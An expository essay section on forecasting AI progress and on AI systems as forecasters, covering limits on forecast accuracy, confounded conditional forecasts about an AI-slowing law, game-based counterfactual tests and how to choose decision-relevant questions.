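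### Whether the limit is in the forecasters or the subject

If AI timelines depend mostly on chance, better forecasters will help very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's general argument for such a limit, which he bases on a study he co-wrote in 2010. In that study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could predict.

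Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, thinks sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a game with a predictable winner. On Metaculus, where many questions are about world politics, skilled forecasters improve on a simple baseline about three times as much as the markets did on football. He gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will become far better than the best humans.

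He then makes three rough guesses about how far they could go, on a scale where an average person scores 0, Metaculus Pros score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The last column is for a case where a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens.

| Basis for the guess | Highest possible score | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best humans as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
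| AI improves on the best humans as much as the elite team Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best human chess players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that the arithmetic is rough and relied heavily on AI. If he is about right, even a nearly perfect forecaster would usually be only 4 to 12 points better than a good market. That difference would matter to someone whose break-even probability was close to the market price, but most of the choices described earlier would stay the same.

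AI may be more predictable than the typical forecasting question, though. Alexander suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. Forecasters' repeated underestimates also point to a fault in the forecasters, since chance would produce errors in both directions. But many of the recent errors share a few causes, which makes them weaker evidence of such a fault than independent errors would be.

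*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives a reason to expect AI's future to become harder to predict. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly came true, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't, and Nardo expects politics and the economy to have more influence on AI from now on. This is a good argument for splitting the work. AI specialists could forecast how soon a milestone would arrive if nobody slowed development down, as the AI Futures Project already does. General forecasters, human or AI, could estimate the chance of a slowdown.

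### Asking what would happen if

Splitting a forecast this way requires conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026, and a new test was some months away.

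Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government, because it doesn't measure the effect of a policy. Suppose a law would slow AI down, but legislators are much more likely to pass it if AI is advancing fast. An accurate forecast could then show faster progress if the law passes than if it doesn't, because the law is more likely to pass when AI is already advancing fast.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
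|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of arrival by 2030 with the law | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of arrival by 2030 without it | 80% | 20% |

The law makes early arrival less likely in both columns. But most of the cases in which it passes are cases of fast progress, so the correct conditional forecasts are

with the law: (0.5 × 0.7 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10%) / 0.40 = 54%

without it: (0.5 × 0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 20%) / 0.60 = 35%

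A minister who saw only these two numbers might wrongly conclude that the law speeds AI up. If legislators tossed a coin to decide whether to pass it, the chance of early arrival would be 35% with the law and 50% without it.

Forecasters can fix this by making separate forecasts for fast and slow progress, and for anything else that affects both the law and the arrival date. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. That is far too many for a human team, but Alexander notes that an AI system could work through them at modest cost. The system would still give the wrong answer if it left out an important factor.

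Nobody can rerun history to check such forecasts, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see the effect. This should show whether AI systems can tell a cause from a coincidence at all. It is weaker evidence about their skill with real laws, because a game has fixed rules that researchers can look up.

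### Choosing the questions

Forecasters could also spend less time predicting when human-level AI will arrive and more time predicting events in the next year or two. They would find out sooner whether they were right, as the respondents to AI Digest's yearly survey did. But accuracy on next year's benchmark scores was only weakly related to people's views on when human-level AI would arrive, so easily scored questions may be of almost no use for predicting that date.

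Between 2022 and 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding shorter-term questions that bear on long-term risks. They interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, about risks from advanced AI. A question in such a tree is good if its answer would change the long-term forecast a lot.

Answering a question may change the forecast without changing the decision. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving early, and forecasters can investigate one of two possible warning signs. As before, preparing gains B if the milestone arrives early and loses C otherwise. In this example, B and C add up to 100.

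| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of early arrival if it appears | 40% | 75% |
| Chance of early arrival if it doesn't | 20% | 25% |
| Average squared change in the forecast | 0.010 | 0.0225 |
| Value if the break-even probability is 22% | 1 | 0 |
| Value if the break-even probability is 50% | 0 | 2.5 |

The second sign changes the forecast more on average. But someone with a break-even probability of 22% would prepare whether or not it appeared, so watching for it wouldn't help them. The first sign is more useful to this person, because they could skip preparing if it didn't appear. For someone with a break-even probability of 50%, only the second sign is worth watching for.

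Forecasters therefore need to know which decisions people face before choosing questions. Good Judgment collects its topics from decision makers for this reason, and it rightly complains that many ForecastBench questions are of little use to them. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* argues that prediction markets already give accurate probabilities on many questions, but rarely on important ones. It adds that a forecast needs reasoning good enough to persuade people with a lot staked on the opposite view. Officials who must justify a decision in public would also need such reasoning.

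Even near-term questions can be hard to judge. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. When AI began proving large numbers of theorems that summer, she decided that her prediction had clearly failed. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the case was more ambiguous when she looked into it. A warning sign that triggers a law would need a stricter definition and someone with the authority to decide whether it had appeared.

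Some decisions still depend on the arrival date. For example, an agency that needs three years to train its staff has to start based on a long-range forecast, however imprecise. Each year, it can use questions about the nearer future to decide whether to train more people or fewer.
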